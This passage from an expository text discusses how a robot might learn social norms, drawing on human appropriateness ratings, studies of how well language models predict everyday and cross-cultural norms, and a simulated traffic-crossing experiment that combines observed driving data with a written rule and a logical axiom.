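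The ratings can therefore help to tell a norm from a preference. If raters agree that visitors may cross the laboratory but visitors still avoid it, they probably dislike crossing it. The raters' own interests don't seem to distort the ratings much. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) reports similar ratings from players, recipients and people with no stake in the game.

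A rating alone doesn't show whether an action is obligatory, prohibited or merely permitted, though. The high rating for an equal split doesn't make it compulsory, since giving $6 was also rated appropriate. To find a duty to sign the book, the researchers would also need a rating for walking past it. Averages can also hide disagreement. Giving away all $10 averaged close to neutral because 43% of raters called it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate.

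A robot should also ask people what they consider appropriate for a robot to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the same method to compare a person playing the giving game with a language model playing on a person's behalf. Raters judged every gift from nothing to $7 less appropriate when the model chose it than when a person did, by up to about 0.2 points. So a learner that watches people can't assume that it has the same permissions they do.

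### Language models as informants

If raters can predict what others will call appropriate, perhaps a language model can too, and a robot could then query it about norms that nobody has demonstrated. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the average ratings 555 Americans gave to 555 combinations of behavior and situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the people did, and GPT-5 came closer than 98% of them.

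The comparison favors the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the people were giving their own ratings. It would be fairer to pay people to predict the average too, as Krupka and Weber did. The models were still very accurate, but their mistakes were systematic. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, while the average human rating was 6.4. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a poor way to check the first.

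Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four models with a survey of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. Their correlation with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behavior such as talking. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers mostly resembled the ones they gave for the United States.

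A model can also mislead a learner about sanctions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open models greatly overestimated how often people respond to a violation by gossiping about it. A learner that relied on these models could give too much weight to people's silence.

A model could supply a starting estimate, such as that laboratories are often closed to visitors and courtyards seldom are, although it could not determine a particular building's unpublished rules. If it put the chance of a laboratory ban at 50%, the original three visits, which favor a ban by about 10 to 1, would raise that to about 91%. The robot could then ask the receptionist only when the model's estimate and the visitors' behavior leave it in doubt.

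### One written rule at a pedestrian crossing

A written rule can cover situations that nobody has demonstrated. Sulc tested how much one rule adds to a record of law-abiding behavior, using simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. A situation consists of the car's position, the color of the light, the type of vehicle, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and whether an emergency vehicle is near. The car can stay still or move forward.

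The model had to discover these norms:

- A car may always wait at the stop line.
- It may enter the crosswalk only on green, with no pedestrian closer than three meters and no emergency vehicle.
- It must not stop on the crosswalk.

The data came from 300 drivers who obeyed all of these rules. In the data, pedestrians crossed only on red, and drivers never hesitated on green. About 81 of the 216 possible situations therefore never occurred, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian closer than three meters. Training treated the moves drivers made in a situation as permitted and the moves they did not make there as forbidden.

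The written rule was "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it". This is correct but incomplete because it doesn't cover pedestrians standing one or two meters away. In the test, 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norms, also met pedestrians near the crosswalk on green. The table shows how often each version flagged a move as forbidden, and how many law-abiding drivers it flagged for at least one violation.

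| What the learner used | Entered with a pedestrian on the crosswalk | Entered with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits | Law-abiding drivers accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of observed moves, all others forbidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| A neural network trained on the data | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| The same network, with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| The data, the rule and "some move is always permitted" | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

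The network trained on data alone flagged none of the cars that drove at a pedestrian on a green light, and it flagged every car that lawfully waited. Its training data included no such situations, and every driver in the data went on green.

The written rule, used as a filter, removed the permission to enter whenever a pedestrian was on the crosswalk. This caught all the dangerous cars, but the network still classified waiting as forbidden. A car with a green light and a pedestrian on the crosswalk therefore had no permitted move, and the model flagged it for waiting.

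The last version adds the axiom that some move is always permitted. The rule forbids entering, so the car must be allowed to wait, and the model learned this without any examples. False alarms about waiting fell from 100% to 24%, though this varied a lot between the five runs. The rule also had some effect on similar situations, and the model became less confident that a car may enter with a pedestrian one meter away.

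The axiom worked only because Sulc built it into the model in a way that training couldn't undo. When the axiom was just another training goal, three of five runs satisfied it by once again permitting the car to drive at the pedestrian. The method also depends on the rule being written correctly, since nothing in the training reveals a wrong one.

No version learned that a car may also wait on green when the pedestrian is farther away. The norms allow it, but no driver did it, so training treated it as forbidden. The written rule doesn't cover these situations, and the axiom doesn't help because it requires only one permitted move, and driving on is permitted. The model has in effect made driving on obligatory, which is the same mistake as concluding that visitors must take the corridor.

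A single question would correct it: "May a driver stay at the stop line when the light is green?" An answer that waiting there is always allowed would apply to all 72 stop-line situations in the training set, including any where nobody waited.
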